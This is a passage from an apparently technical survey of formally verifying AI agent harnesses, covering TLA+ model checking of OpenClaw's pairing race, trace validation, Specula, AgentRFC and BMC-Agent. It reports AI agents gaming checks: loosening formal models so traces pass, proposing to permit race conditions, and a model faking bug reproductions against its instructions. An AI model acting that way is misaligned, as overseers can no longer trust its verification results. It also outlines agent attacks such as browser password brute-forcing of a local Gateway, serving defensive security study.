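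AI should reduce much of this expense. Ho and colleagues report that agents already do most of the tedious work of updating proofs when the code or tools change. *VerusWeave* (2026) measures proof repair separately, using concurrent programs written for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Concurrent code is closer to a harness than cryptography is. When a developer reorganises code without changing what it should do, the theorem statements stay the same, so Lean can check the repaired proof and nobody has to read it. Signal automatically reruns the proofs for its new ratchet code when the code changes, so developers learn quickly if they have broken an invariant.

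A deliberate change of behaviour also changes the theorem, so people have to review the specification again. For example, OpenClaw's saved "always allow" approvals have a new directory limit. In a verified version, the definition of a valid approval would gain a condition on the directory, and an agent could probably repair the affected proofs within hours. But older saved approvals contain no directory, so the developers would have to choose whether to reject them, ask users to confirm each one, or keep accepting them everywhere. An implementation of any of these choices could be proved correct against a matching specification.

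## Model-checking an abstract model of an existing agent

A team can also keep its existing agent, describe part of it in a formal model, and use a model checker to search the model for violations. This takes far less work than building a verified replacement, because an engineer writes perhaps a page or two for each mechanism and doesn't have to find a proof. The result is weaker because it applies to the formal model rather than the program, and usually only to small instances of the model.

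OpenClaw's developers took this route with TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for describing systems as sequences of states. A description in TLA+ has a formula called Init, which picks out the initial states, and a formula called Next, which relates each state to the states that may follow it. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, a study of the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, give the usual way of combining them:

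$$\mathrm{Spec} \triangleq \mathrm{Init} \wedge \Box[\mathrm{Next}]_{\mathrm{vars}}.$$

The system starts in a state that satisfies Init, and every step either satisfies Next or leaves all the variables unchanged. Because steps may leave the variables unchanged, a program can take internal steps and still refine the model.

The model checker TLC explores every reachable state of a finite instance of a TLA+ model. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes other TLA+ tools. Apalache uses an SMT solver for bounded searches, and TLAPS checks proofs, which can cover instances of any size. OpenClaw's documentation mentions only TLC.

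### From running code to a formal model

OpenClaw's pairing mechanism is small enough to serve as an example. When a stranger writes to the assistant, the harness withholds the message and replies with an eight-character code, which the owner can approve to let the stranger message the assistant. According to OpenClaw's documentation in May 2026, a code expires after an hour, and each channel, such as Telegram, holds at most three pending requests by default. The harness ignores further requests until one expires or the owner approves one.

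An engineer first chooses the variables. To check the limit, we need to know which requests are pending and how far the harness has got with each one, but not the eight characters, the message text or the sender's name. A counterexample can't involve a fact that the formal model omits, so this choice rules out finding some bugs.

Next, the engineer chooses the model's steps. A step in TLA+ is indivisible, so the engineer has to find out what the real program does without interruption. If the harness reads the file of pending requests, counts them, and writes the new request a moment later, the model needs two steps, because another request may be processed between the count and the write. Combining them into one step would hide the bug that this can cause.

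Some steps come from outside the program, such as codes expiring, connections failing, and attackers sending messages. Zheng and Zhang separate steps that the protocol permits, harmless events in the environment, and explicit abilities of an attacker, so a counterexample shows whether the violation needs an attacker. For example, two honest strangers could break the pairing limit by writing at the same moment, though an attacker who sends many requests makes this violation much more likely.

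An invariant can also be weaker than the sentence it replaces, as FormalJudge's hotel formula was. One of Zheng and Zhang's principles is that every operation must produce a corresponding audit record. Their formal version is

$$\mathrm{audit\_count} \ge \mathrm{msg\_count}.$$

A system that logs one message twice and another not at all satisfies this formula but violates the sentence. Comparing two numbers takes less computation than matching each message with its own record, which may explain the choice of formula.

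Finally, the engineer sets the bounds, such as the number of requests, and runs TLC. Zheng and Zhang used two or three agents and two capabilities. They checked each invariant in a separate run because TLC normally stops at the first violation.

Like Cheng and colleagues, Zheng and Zhang separate real bugs from violations caused by mistakes in the formal model, and they have another category for cases where the documents don't settle what should happen. They checked five protocols against 11 principles and found 33 violations, but some were of principles that the protocol never promised to follow. When they joined pairs of protocols through a shared bridge, 20 of 21 invariants failed. This could mean that nobody has designed these bridges safely, or that the formal models assume the worst about them. Outsiders can't yet tell which, because Zheng and Zhang are withholding the full counterexamples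 until the affected projects have had time to respond.

### The pairing race

Suppose the limit is one pending request and two strangers write at the same time. OpenClaw's documentation calls the faulty design a "non-atomic begin/commit cap race". The TLA+ below illustrates that design but is not OpenClaw's own file. A prime marks a variable's value after the step, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `\E` means "there is".

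```
Init == /\ pending = {}
        /\ stage = [r \in Requests |-> "new"]

Check(r) == /\ stage[r] = "new"
            /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![r] =
                 IF Cardinality(pending) < MaxPending
                 THEN "cleared" ELSE "refused"]
            /\ UNCHANGED pending

Write(r) == /\ stage[r] = "cleared"
            /\ pending' = pending \union {r}
            /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![r] = "stored"]

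Next == \E r \in Requests : Check(r) \/ Write(r)

WithinLimit == Cardinality(pending) <= MaxPending
```

Check reads the number of pending requests and clears or refuses a new request. Write stores a cleared request without reading the number again. WithinLimit is the invariant.

Requests A and B must each check before writing, so their steps can occur in six orders. If a request's check fails, we count that request's write as a step that does nothing.

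| Order | Pending at the end |
|---|---|
| Check A, write A, check B, write B | 1 |
| Check A, check B, write A, write B | 2 |
| Check A, check B, write B, write A | 2 |
| Check B, check A, write A, write B | 2 |
| Check B, check A, write B, write A | 2 |
| Check B, write B, check A, write A | 1 |

In the four orders that break the limit, both checks happen before either write, so both find an empty store. TLC searches the reachable states rather than running each order in turn. It starts from the initial state, computes the states that can follow, then the states that can follow those, and so on, discarding any it has already seen. The six orders pass through only 11 different states, and only one has two pending requests. TLC reports a shortest path to that state, which takes four steps.

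The fix is to make checking and writing a single step:

```
Request(r) == /\ stage[r] = "new"
              /\ IF Cardinality(pending) < MaxPending
                 THEN /\ pending' = pending \union {r}
                      /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![r] = "stored"]
                 ELSE /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![r] = "refused"]
                      /\ UNCHANGED pending
```

Only two orders now remain, A before B and B before A. In both, the store is already full when the second request runs, so the four bad orders can no longer occur. TLC reports five reachable states and no violation.

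A real program usually implements an atomic step with a lock, which has to cover everything that writes to the store. OpenClaw keeps its pending requests in a file for each channel. The command-line tool that lists them can also write to these files, because OpenClaw's *Pairing CLI* says that listing can remove expired or excess requests. In the version from late November 2026, the tool therefore works through the Gateway that owns the files, or takes exclusive ownership if no Gateway owns them. If the Gateway refuses or gives an unclear reply, the tool does not edit the files directly. This is the right kind of rule, and it concerns a third participant, the tool, which a formal model with two incoming requests leaves out.

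This race does little harm, because the owner only sees one extra request and the stranger still needs approval to get in. But the same pattern can be much more serious elsewhere. In May 2026, The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) reported two races in the code that confines the agent to a sandbox. In both, an attacker could change something after the program checked it and before the program used it. One race let an attacker read files outside the sandbox, and the other allowed writing them. OpenClaw's developers fixed both in version 2026.4.22. None of the project's published claims covers this code.

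### Why some runs are supposed to fail

In late October 2026, OpenClaw's documentation listed eight claims, with 18 runs in which TLC should find no violation and 17 in which it should find one. Every claim has at least one run of each kind. For the pairing limit, TLC should find a violation in the run that uses the two-step version and none in the run that uses the atomic version.

The faulty version guards against vacuous successes like the one in the session example, which badly chosen bounds can also cause. Suppose an engineer keeps the two-step design but sets the limit to three, OpenClaw's real default, and still allows only two requests. The store can never hold more than two, so TLC finds no violation even though the design has the race. The output doesn't indicate that the bounds are too small. But if the team has labelled this run as one that must fail, its success shows that something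 is wrong with the setup.

The race reappears with four requests and a limit of three, and breaks the limit in 2,160 of the 2,520 possible orders. Exposing it takes less computation if the limit is lowered to one. In general, the limit in the formal model has to be smaller than the number of requests, whatever the limit is in the product.

A faulty version of the model is most informative when it differs from the good one only in the fault. If it also has more requests or a stronger attacker, its failure doesn't show that the check of the good version would have detected the same fault. A developer can also turn the counterexample's steps into a test of the real program.

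### OpenClaw's claims one by one

The **gateway exposure** claim is that accepting connections from beyond the loopback address (the one a computer uses to talk to itself) without authentication can make remote compromise possible, and that a token or password blocks attackers who don't have it. The first part is a possibility rather than an invariant, so the evidence for it is a failing run, in which the model checker refutes the statement that compromise never happens.

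The rest depends heavily on what the attacker can do. Oasis Security (2026) demonstrated an attack on a Gateway even though it had a password and accepted only local connections. Any web page the owner visited could connect to the Gateway, because the owner's browser runs on the same computer. The page could then try hundreds of passwords a second, since the Gateway didn't limit local attempts. Once the page had the right password, the Gateway accepted it as a trusted device without asking the owner. A fix came within 24 hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*.

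If a formal model includes only remote attackers who either know the password or don't, none of its runs corresponds to this attack. The model checker would report success, which would be correct under the model's assumptions but wouldn't help the owner. To find the attack, an engineer would have had to include a local attacker and a password-guessing step in the model, and so would have had to suspect most of the attack beforehand.

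**Command approval.** A command may run on a paired device only if the device has declared it, the allowlist permits it and, where the settings require it, the owner has given a live approval. Approvals use tokens "to prevent replay, in the model", a claim that doesn't extend to the software itself. Before version 2026.2.23, an approval for one device could work on another, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25110 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026). Before version 2026.2.26, someone who had an approval's identifier could reuse it with different environment variables, according to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.26*, which rates the flaw as low severity. A formal model with one device and no environment variables can't represent either flaw. To represent both, the command $c$ in the approval gate would have to include the device and the environment.

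The basic claim about pairing is that requests expire on time and stay within the limit. Further claims cover overlapping and duplicate requests. If the same stranger sends two messages at once, each check may find no existing request from that sender, and the harness then stores two. With a limit of two, the invariant about the limit still holds, so duplicates need a separate invariant. The formal model's variables must also be able to represent duplicates. If the model stores pending requests as a set of senders, adding the same sender twice changes nothing, and TLC can never find a duplicate.

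**Mention gating.** In a group chat, the owner can require people to mention the assistant before it responds. The claim is that an unauthorised control command can't get around this rule, which implies that an authorised one may. For each message, we can write the condition as

$$\mathrm{processed} \Rightarrow \mathrm{mentioned} \vee (\mathrm{command} \wedge \mathrm{authorised}).$$

An easy mistake is to omit the "authorised" check, and TLC then finds a case where the harness processes a stranger's command that contains no mention. The three conditions on the right have only eight combinations, so a careful person could check them by hand. The formal model is more useful if settings or permissions can change while a message waits.

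**Session routing.** Direct messages from different people must not end up in the same session unless somebody has linked or configured them to. As noted earlier, this exception is ambiguous. Two further runs check that a channel's own setting overrides the general one, and that links merge sessions only within the linked group. These properties are about which session a configuration produces, so the checker mostly tries different configurations rather than different orders of events. To check the property about links, the formal model needs at least one person outside the linked group. With only two linked people, a bug that merged everybody's sessions would look the same as correct behaviour.

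The remaining claim is that the harness processes an event only once, even if a messaging service retries and delivers it twice. If the event has no identifier, the harness has to recognise it by something else, and a poor substitute could make it treat two different messages as duplicates and discard one. The formal model must therefore be checked for lost messages as well as repeated ones, because a harness that discarded every message would pass a check for repeats alone.

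### How the states multiply

With $n$ requests and two steps each, there are $(2n)!/2^n$ possible orders. The number of states grows more slowly, because many orders lead to the same state. In the two-step version with a limit of one, each request is new, cleared, stored or refused. Every combination with at least one stored request is reachable, which gives $4^n - 3^n$ states. If no request is stored, none can have been refused, so each is new or cleared. This adds $2^n$ states, for a total of $4^n - 3^n + 2^n$.

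| Requests | Possible orders | Orders that break the limit | States | States with symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 90 | 72 | 45 | 14 |
| 4 | 2,520 | 2,160 | 191 | 25 |
| 5 | 113,400 | 100,800 | 813 | 41 |
| 10 | about 2.4 quadrillion | about 2.3 quadrillion | 990,551 | 231 |

These counts assume that the search continues after the first violation. Each extra request multiplies the number of states by about four, and the state counts of independent parts multiply together, which is called state explosion. Two channels with five requests each have $813^2$ states, or 660,969, and three channels have more than 537 million. For a tool that synchronises files, Syncline's *Formal verification* reports that TLC finishes in under a minute with two clients and one document, but can take 5 to 30 minutes with three clients and two documents, exploring millions of states.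 A formal model of a whole harness, with sessions, approvals, schedules and retries, would have far too many states to check. This is one reason OpenClaw's developers checked mechanisms separately, although separate checks can't detect a bug that arises only when two mechanisms interact.

Abstraction removes details, and with them the bugs that depend on those details. Before version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw counted pending requests for each channel instead of for each account, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41346* (2026). If two accounts shared a channel, requests to one could use up all the places and block new strangers from pairing with the other. Corgea's *OpenClaw* adds that the flaw gave nobody access to data. OpenClaw claims that overlapping requests can't exceed the limit "for a channel". A formal model of that claim doesn't need accounts, and the flawed program satisfies it. The corrected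 program may violate it, because two accounts with three places each can presumably hold six pending requests on one channel. The documentation still contained the old wording in October.

**Symmetry** lets TLC treat A and B as interchangeable. A state where A is in the store and B is new is essentially the same as the reverse, so TLC can keep one state for both. The last column of the table shows how much this saves. TLC relies on the engineer's declaration that the items are interchangeable and doesn't check it. OpenClaw's old Google Chat code took the first matching account in a list, so the accounts' order mattered. A formal model that fixed the order of the list and also declared the accounts symmetric could miss states in which the code picks the wrong account. Symmetry can also give wrong answers for liveness properties.

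**Bounds** exclude everything above a certain size. Engineers often defend small bounds with what Daniel Jackson, who designed the Alloy language, calls the small scope hypothesis, the idea that most design errors show up in small instances. The pairing race fits this hypothesis, since two requests are enough to trigger the race when the limit is one. But it is only a hypothesis about typical errors, and the run with a limit of three shows how easily a badly chosen bound can hide an error.

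Sometimes an engineer can split the problem instead. In *Towards a Formal Verification of the Lightning Network with TLA+*, Grundmann and Hartenstein found that a model of a Bitcoin payment network with several participants had too many states to check, so they wrote intermediate specifications between the detailed protocol and the properties they wanted to verify.

A proof removes the bound. For the atomic pairing step, the proof is very short. The store starts empty, and a request enters it only when the number of pending requests is below the limit, so the number can never exceed the limit. Larger mechanisms need strengthened invariants, as the approval gate did. *TLAPS-Bench* describes TILAPIA, an environment where coding agents write such proofs, using TLC's counterexamples to correct their candidate invariants before TLAPS checks the final proof. OpenClaw's pairing rules look like a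 good target, though a proof would still cover only the formal model.

### What the published claims are worth now

OpenClaw's documentation warns that the formal models and the TypeScript code can drift apart, and that a successful run covers only the states that TLC explored. It also says that some claims assume the owner has deployed OpenClaw correctly and supplied correct settings. That is a large assumption for software that people install on their own laptops. The documentation doesn't give the bounds for any run, so readers can't judge whether they were large enough.

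A more basic problem is that outsiders can no longer run the checks. At the end of May 2026, the OpenClaw documentation included instructions for downloading the formal models from a separate repository and running TLC. By 8 July, it still included the instructions but warned that GitHub returned "Repository not found". The 28 October version had dropped the instructions. It used the past tense to say that the developers "maintained" the formal models there, and advised readers to ask the maintainers for a current location. None of these versions explains why the repository disappeared, and the maintainers may have restored it since.

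The October text also says that there is no continuous integration, meaning that OpenClaw's repository doesn't run the checks automatically when the code changes. Even if it did, TLC would give the same answer as before when a developer changed the TypeScript and nobody changed the formal model. OpenClaw calls its collection a "security regression suite", but without a link to the code it can detect only regressions in the formal models. For example, the July text described the default for direct messages as isolated and the October text described it as shared, but the names of the runs stayed the same. Without the files, nobody outside the project can tell whether the developers changed the formal model or only its description.

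The claims are best read as a list of what OpenClaw's developers intend, with some evidence that they thought carefully about races and replays. They are not evidence that the installed version behaves that way. To rely on them, a company would need the files, the OpenClaw version each file describes, the bounds, and TLC's output for both the failing and the successful runs.

Copies of the repository on other sites can't fill this gap by themselves, because without the original a reader can't tell whether a copy is complete, which version it is, or whether somebody has edited it. A reader might still infer from a copy which variables and attackers the developers had in mind, and a maintainer could confirm that the copy is genuine.

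Rebuilding the smaller formal models may be easier than recovering them. The pairing example takes about twenty lines, and the published claims are specific enough to suggest invariants for the rest. AI also reduces the effort. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes using AI to write TLA+ models of two existing Raft libraries. But whoever rebuilds OpenClaw's formal models has to take the steps from the current TypeScript, because the published claims require checking and writing to be atomic but don't establish whether the code makes them atomic.

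## Checking that results hold for the real code

Nothing connects OpenClaw's TypeScript to its formal models, which leaves room for a model-code gap, meaning any difference between a formal model and the program that it should describe. Let $C$ be the set of runs that the program can produce, written in the formal model's terms, and let $M$ be the set of runs that the formal model permits. They can differ in two directions:

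- The formal model may omit behaviour that the code has, so that some run is in $C$ but not in $M$. The checker never examines that run, and if the run violates an invariant, the bug stays hidden.
- The formal model may permit behaviour that the code lacks, so that some run is in $M$ but not in $C$. If that run violates an invariant, the checker raises a false alarm about something that can't happen.

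TLC can miss a real race or report a false one when the formal model doesn't match the program. If the program checks and writes in two separate steps but the model combines them into one, TLC misses the race. It reports a race that never occurs if the program holds a lock during both steps but the model omits the lock.

When $C \subseteq M$, an invariant that holds throughout the formal model also holds for the program, so it is safer for the model to permit too much behaviour than too little. But the extra behaviour can cause false alarms, which somebody has to investigate, and the easiest way to silence one is to remove behaviour from the model, which may hide a real bug. For claims about what is possible, permitting too much is the riskier error. OpenClaw's claim that an exposed Gateway can be compromised rests on a run of the model in which that happens, and the claim loses its support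 if the code can't perform that run.

### Comparing recorded runs with a formal model

Trace validation records runs of the real program and checks that the formal model permits them, to find behaviour the model omits. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this with TLC. A developer adds logging calls where the program completes a step, such as sending a message or writing to disk. Each call records changes to the model's variables and, optionally, the name of the step. A script merges the logs of the separate processes. TLC then searches the model, using an added variable to track the current log line, and takes only steps that agree with that line.

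Logs are often incomplete, because some values are too large to record or the program holds them only in encrypted form. TLC may fill in any values that fit. If $S$ is the set of finite runs that the formal model permits, and $T$ is the set of runs that agree with the log, the check succeeds when

$$S \cap T \neq \varnothing.$$

One matching run is enough, even if it isn't the run that took place.

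Suppose a team's harness has the pairing race, and the team compares the harness with the atomic formal model, in which the race is impossible. The limit is one pending request.

| What the harness did | What the log records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stored A, then refused B | Both outcomes | Accepted |
| Stored both A and B | Both outcomes | Rejected |
| Stored both A and B | Only that the harness handled A and B | Accepted |

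The check exposes the race only if the requests overlap during the recording and the log includes the outcome of each request. The faulty harness behaves correctly when requests arrive one after the other. If the log leaves out the outcomes, TLC can treat B as refused.

Detailed logs also make the search much smaller. Cirstea and colleagues recorded a run of 90 events in which 16 participants agreed to commit a transaction. With full information in the log, TLC visited 91 states. With only the event names, a depth-first search visited about 557,000 states, and a breadth-first search didn't finish within an hour.

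Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every system they tried, but not all of them were bugs. One formal model was too strict because it prohibited a node from sending itself a message, which the program allowed. Other mismatches arose because the program did in one step what the formal model did in two. A real bug can occur if a transaction manager counts "ready" messages instead of recording who sent them. When a participant resends its message after a timeout, the manager counts it twice and may commit too early. An agent's harness that counted approvals this way could have the same bug.

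The most encouraging case is Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which had code but no formal specification of its consensus algorithm. Engineers wrote a formal model from the source code and corrected it by comparing it with recorded runs of the existing tests, a method called trace validation. The model checker TLC then found serious violations of safety properties in the model. The engineers turned these counterexamples into new tests, which confirmed previously unknown problems in the program. CCF now runs trace validation automatically whenever the code changes, while OpenClaw's checks have no such link to the code.

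Recorded runs can't establish full conformance, however many a team collects. A harness has unlimited possible runs, and the recordings include only those produced by the tests, delays and failures the team tried. Races are rare, so a thousand successful recordings may contain none, and logging can change the timing enough to make a race disappear. The developer also decides which points in the code count as completed steps, which Cirstea and colleagues give as the main reason their method offers no formal guarantee.

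One can also work in the other direction, generating runs from the formal model and replaying them in the program. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports that this exposed wrong branches and assignments in formal models. But the paper calls the method unsound, because a formal model that lacks some behaviour never generates a run that would reveal the omission. Only a refinement proof covers every run, and it needs a mathematical account of what the code does.

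### How Specula corrects its formal models

Language models can now write the formal model, but it doesn't always describe the right program. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* recounts how the researchers behind Specula asked Claude for a specification of etcd's Raft library. The result ran in TLC and looked polished, but it resembled the specification from the original Raft paper and reflected very little of etcd's own details.

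Specula therefore has its agents build the formal model from the code and test the model against the code. The agents first infer invariants, then use them to decide what the model needs. For Papaya, a concurrent hash table, one invariant is that no entry gets lost. The model includes the status byte and pointer of each slot but leaves out the hash function, which can't affect that invariant. The agents also record where in the code each of the model's variables and steps comes from.

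They then derive smaller formal models for particular scenarios, often ones that appear fragile based on past fixes or issue reports. In an etcd scenario about stale reads, they switch off crashes and replace the voting procedure with one step that picks a leader the vote could have produced. This keeps the search manageable but misses any bug that requires a crash or a half-finished election.

The next step is trace validation, in which the agents add logging at the recorded places in the code, run the system, and compare the logs with the formal model. If a run doesn't fit, they fix the formal model or the logging. A language model can easily cheat at this step, because a formal model that permits everything passes every trace validation. The newsletter Computer Things describes similar behaviour, in which an agent that had found a race condition often suggested changing the specification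 to allow race conditions.

Cheng and colleagues give an example from the Raft code in Kudu, a storage system. To make a recorded run fit, an agent changed the formal model so that a server always overwrote the end of its log when it received new entries. The run then passed, but in the model a delayed message could now erase a committed entry. The real code prevents this by overwriting only entries that conflict. Specula caught the mistake because it also model-checks every repaired formal model against the protocol's invariants, and this one broke the rule that servers never disagree about committed entries. Trace validation tends to catch formal models that permit too little, and checking invariants tends to catch those that permit too much.

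Trace validation can miss an incorrect change to the formal model. Suppose TLC finds a real bug, but the agent mistakes it for an error in the formal model and tightens the model until the bad state is impossible. Cheng and colleagues expect trace validation to reject the tightened version, but it will do so only if a recorded run contains the behaviour that the agent removed, and ordinary runs seldom reach the bugs that Specula looks for. Cheng and colleagues do acknowledge that trace validation is incomplete and that a formal model can stay inconsistent with the code.

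Finally, the agents try to reproduce each violation in the real program. They first write a test that calls the system as a client would. If the violation doesn't occur, they add delays between the calls, then set up a starting state like one a crash might leave behind, and as a last resort add delays inside the program. They may not insert an illegal state, call private functions directly or change the program's logic. If they still can't reproduce the violation, they investigate whether the formal model is wrong or the timing is hard to control. A successful replay shows that the real code can produce the violation, but replay can't reveal bugs that the formal model omits.

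### What Specula found

Cheng and colleagues applied Specula to 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new and 42 were known but unfixed. Model checking exposed 200 of them, and the agents found the rest while reading and modelling the code. The researchers reported 89 bugs to developers, who have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

The 68 confirmed bugs are the firmest evidence, because a replay can't show that the developers wanted the invariant to hold. Four projects account for 46 of the confirmations. One of the more impressive finds is a deadlock that had existed for at least five years in libgomp, the library that runs parallel programs compiled with GCC. The run that found it took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review.

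The process matters as much as the language model. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Claude Opus 4.8. The same language model found two in Claude Code without special tools, and three with the official TLA+ tools. But weaker language models can't follow the process well. Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs with Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5. In six cases, Sonnet also faked a reproduction by putting the running system into an illegal state, which its instructions prohibited. Cheng and colleagues didn't see this with Opus.

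Checking a system cost between \$19 and \$168 in language-model fees, with a median of \$57, and took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours. By comparison, some of the same researchers had spent months writing such specifications by hand. The checks can find bugs but can't guarantee their absence, because the agents may leave out relevant behaviour or fail to infer an important invariant.

None of the 48 systems is agent software. Most are consensus libraries, databases, blockchain components and libraries for concurrent programming, and none of their seven languages is TypeScript. The claim that Specula would work on OpenClaw is therefore an inference. The inference is reasonable for pairing, message queues and approvals, where the likely faults are races, retries and crashes, as in a database. TLA+ also doesn't depend on the program's language, though the logging does.

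The safeguard against overfitting may transfer less well to OpenClaw. Many of the 48 systems implement Raft or another published algorithm whose rules experts have studied for years, so an agent that loosens the formal model soon breaks a rule that nobody disputes. OpenClaw's session rules exist only in its documents and code, and they can be ambiguous, as the question about "configured" sessions showed. An agent could loosen the formal model and then reinterpret the rule to match, so a maintainer would have to approve the main invariants before the agents start repairing anything.

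### Replaying counterexamples against agent protocols

Zheng and Zhang studied agent software, but they looked at the protocols that connect agents rather than a whole harness. Their AgentRFC work starts from the written protocol. For the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, they extracted 37 clauses from eight documents and recorded whether each was a "must", a "should" or a "may". They convert such clauses into structured records and then into TLA+, so a reader can trace each step back to a clause or an explicit assumption.

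Their 11 principles require:

- agents with verifiable identities;
- descriptions of tools and capabilities that nobody can forge;
- delegation that never adds authority;
- system prompts that outside text can't change;
- explicit consent for sensitive operations;
- complete audit records;
- safe behaviour after errors;
- credentials that expire with the session;
- well-formed messages;
- a complete account of how sessions begin, pause and end;
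- properties that survive when protocols are joined.

The rule about credentials, for example, is

$$\mathrm{session}[s] = \text{closed} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{credentials}[s] = \text{revoked}.$$

In one possible counterexample, a session is opened and then closed, but its credential stays valid. An adapter translates the open and close steps into calls to a real MCP server, and the test checks whether the server has revoked the credential. If it has, the violation exists only in the formal model or the written protocol. The adapters also have an offline mode that uses a simulated server, which is useful for testing the test suite but can't confirm a flaw in real software.

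Some violations break a rule in the written protocol. According to Zheng and Zhang, the MCP specification requires servers to sanitise tool output, but the reference software did not do this when they examined it. By contrast, the agent-to-agent protocol A2A sets no limits on delegation, so a violation there is a reason to change the protocol rather than a coding error.

The evidence from live software is still limited. Zheng and Zhang report in their introduction that 42 tests confirmed violations in reference software and official servers. In their discussion, they say that this testing is ongoing, and they don't say how many of the 33 violations in the formal models the tests confirmed.

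*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer results for MCP without a model checker. It compares the protocol with the official Python and TypeScript libraries that many MCP clients and servers share. Some rules come from a machine-readable schema, so ordinary code can compare them with the libraries' own checks. For example, the schema limits a field called costPriority to values between 0 and 1, but the Python library accepted 1001. Other rules are written in prose and need more judgement, such as the rule that a server must not ask the user for input in a way that the client doesn't support. For these, a language model reads the relevant functions and suggests possible violations. MCPGuard then investigates them in the wider code and, where it can, by running the library.

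This process confirmed 13 gaps in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript library, and the libraries' developers reproduced them. Both libraries had passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite, which mostly sends valid messages and so seldom tests whether a library rejects invalid ones. The follow-up investigation was needed because only 5 of the language model's 39 proposed violations were confirmed, compared with 27 of the 44 from the schema. In one rejected case, a function appeared to accept requests before the session had started, but another layer of the library blocked them.

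### Checking the code itself

A bounded model checker for code reduces the model-code gap by analyzing the program directly, so nobody has to write a separate formal model. CBMC, for example, translates C code into logical constraints, following each loop up to a fixed number of times, and a solver looks for an input that causes a violation. But large programs produce constraints that are too big to solve, and checking one function alone requires assumptions about the code around it.

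*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the MCPGuard team) describes BMC-Agent, a system that uses language models to supply these assumptions. For each function, it infers a contract made up of a precondition that callers must meet and a postcondition that the function guarantees. When CBMC checks a caller, it can use the postcondition in place of the called function's code.

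The paper's example is a function that reads four bytes starting at an address $p$. A language model might first propose the precondition that $p$ isn't null. CBMC finds a counterexample in which $p$ points to only two bytes, so the function reads past the end. BMC-Agent then checks whether any caller in the program can pass such an address. None can, because the callers check the length first, so the language model strengthens the precondition to require four readable bytes. CBMC accepts the function under this contract, and every caller now has to meet the new precondition.

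A language model could hide a real bug the same way, by writing a precondition that excludes the bad input. BMC-Agent therefore uses the solver to check whether any known caller can violate the new precondition, and rejects the change if one can. This check covers only callers in the program. If code outside the program can also call the function, it may pass a shorter buffer, and somebody has to decide whether that is the caller's mistake or a security flaw.

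BMC-Agent tests the surviving counterexamples further. It replaces the contracts of called functions with the real code, works backwards through the callers to see whether they can produce the counterexample's input, and tries to trigger the fault in a compiled program. A language model then judges whether the situation could arise in the deployed system. On VibeOS, a small operating system written with much help from language models, BMC-Agent produced 3,670 raw counterexamples. It reduced these to 43 reports, and the researchers confirmed 21 of them by reading the source.

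The researchers also compared BMC-Agent with established tools on two standard benchmark sets. On 27 tasks from an Amazon library, BMC-Agent only matched CBMC. Both proved 18 of the 20 safe programs correct and found all seven bugs, without false alarms. The other set contained 29 Linux driver programs, each with an error that some run can reach.

| Tool | Errors reached (of 29) | Programs wrongly declared safe |
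|---|---|---|
| BMC-Agent using CBMC | 18 | 0 |
| BMC-Agent using ESBMC | 15 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 13 | 0 |
| CBMC alone | 10 | 0 |
| ESBMC alone | 10 | 1 |

The contracts appear to help most where a program is too large to check in one piece. This set can't measure false alarms, since every program in it has an error.

BMC-Agent has also found faults in software that people use. By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had merged 14 of the 42 fixes that Sun and colleagues proposed. The researchers count another 68 defects in 11 other projects, but they confirmed those through their own source review, so the Linux figure is better supported. Most of the Linux fixes correct how code cleans up after a failed operation. For example, one driver switched off a clock even though the device had failed to suspend. An agent's harness has many such error paths.

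FM-Agent, which relies on a language model's reasoning instead of a solver, reported 120 bugs in VibeOS, of which the researchers confirmed 20. Six of these involved functions that didn't do what their callers relied on or that did things in the wrong order, such as reporting success after part of an operation had failed. BMC-Agent confirmed no bugs of that kind in VibeOS and mostly found arithmetic and memory errors. TypeScript already prevents most memory errors, so BMC-Agent's bug totals overstate its relevance to OpenClaw. The researchers looked for defects in C, C++ and Rust code, and a TypeScript version would need a different underlying checker.

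When BMC-Agent reports that a function is clean, the result holds only up to the chosen number of loop iterations, and only if the contracts and other assumptions are right. It marks some checks as inconclusive, usually because the solver ran out of time or memory.

### Why no checker can decide every case

Better engineering will reduce these limits, but it can't produce a tool that settles every question about every program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for all programs and inputs, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to any question about what a program computes, rather than how it's written, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

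The reasoning is easy to apply to agents. Suppose somebody has a checker $D$ that always determines whether a harness can run an unapproved command. Take any program $P$ and input $x$, and build a harness $H$ that first simulates $P$ on $x$ without touching anything else. If the simulation stops, $H$ deletes the documents folder without asking. Then

$$D(H) = \text{yes} \iff P \text{ stops on } x.$$

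So we could use $D$ to decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument applies to deciding whether a program does only what a given formal model permits, unless the model permits everything. Therefore, no general tool can close the model-code gap automatically.

The theorem rules out only a checker that works on every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Useful tools give up at least one of these properties. A proof assistant needs a person or an agent to find the proof, CBMC checks executions only up to a bound, a type checker rejects some programs that would have worked, and trace validation accepts some programs that are wrong. Developers can also make the approval gate easier to check by keeping it small and avoiding complicated loops.

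In practice, a checker cannot explore all of a real computer's states, although finite memory makes this possible in principle. One gigabyte of memory has about $2^{8.6 \text{ billion}}$ possible states.

### What agent code adds

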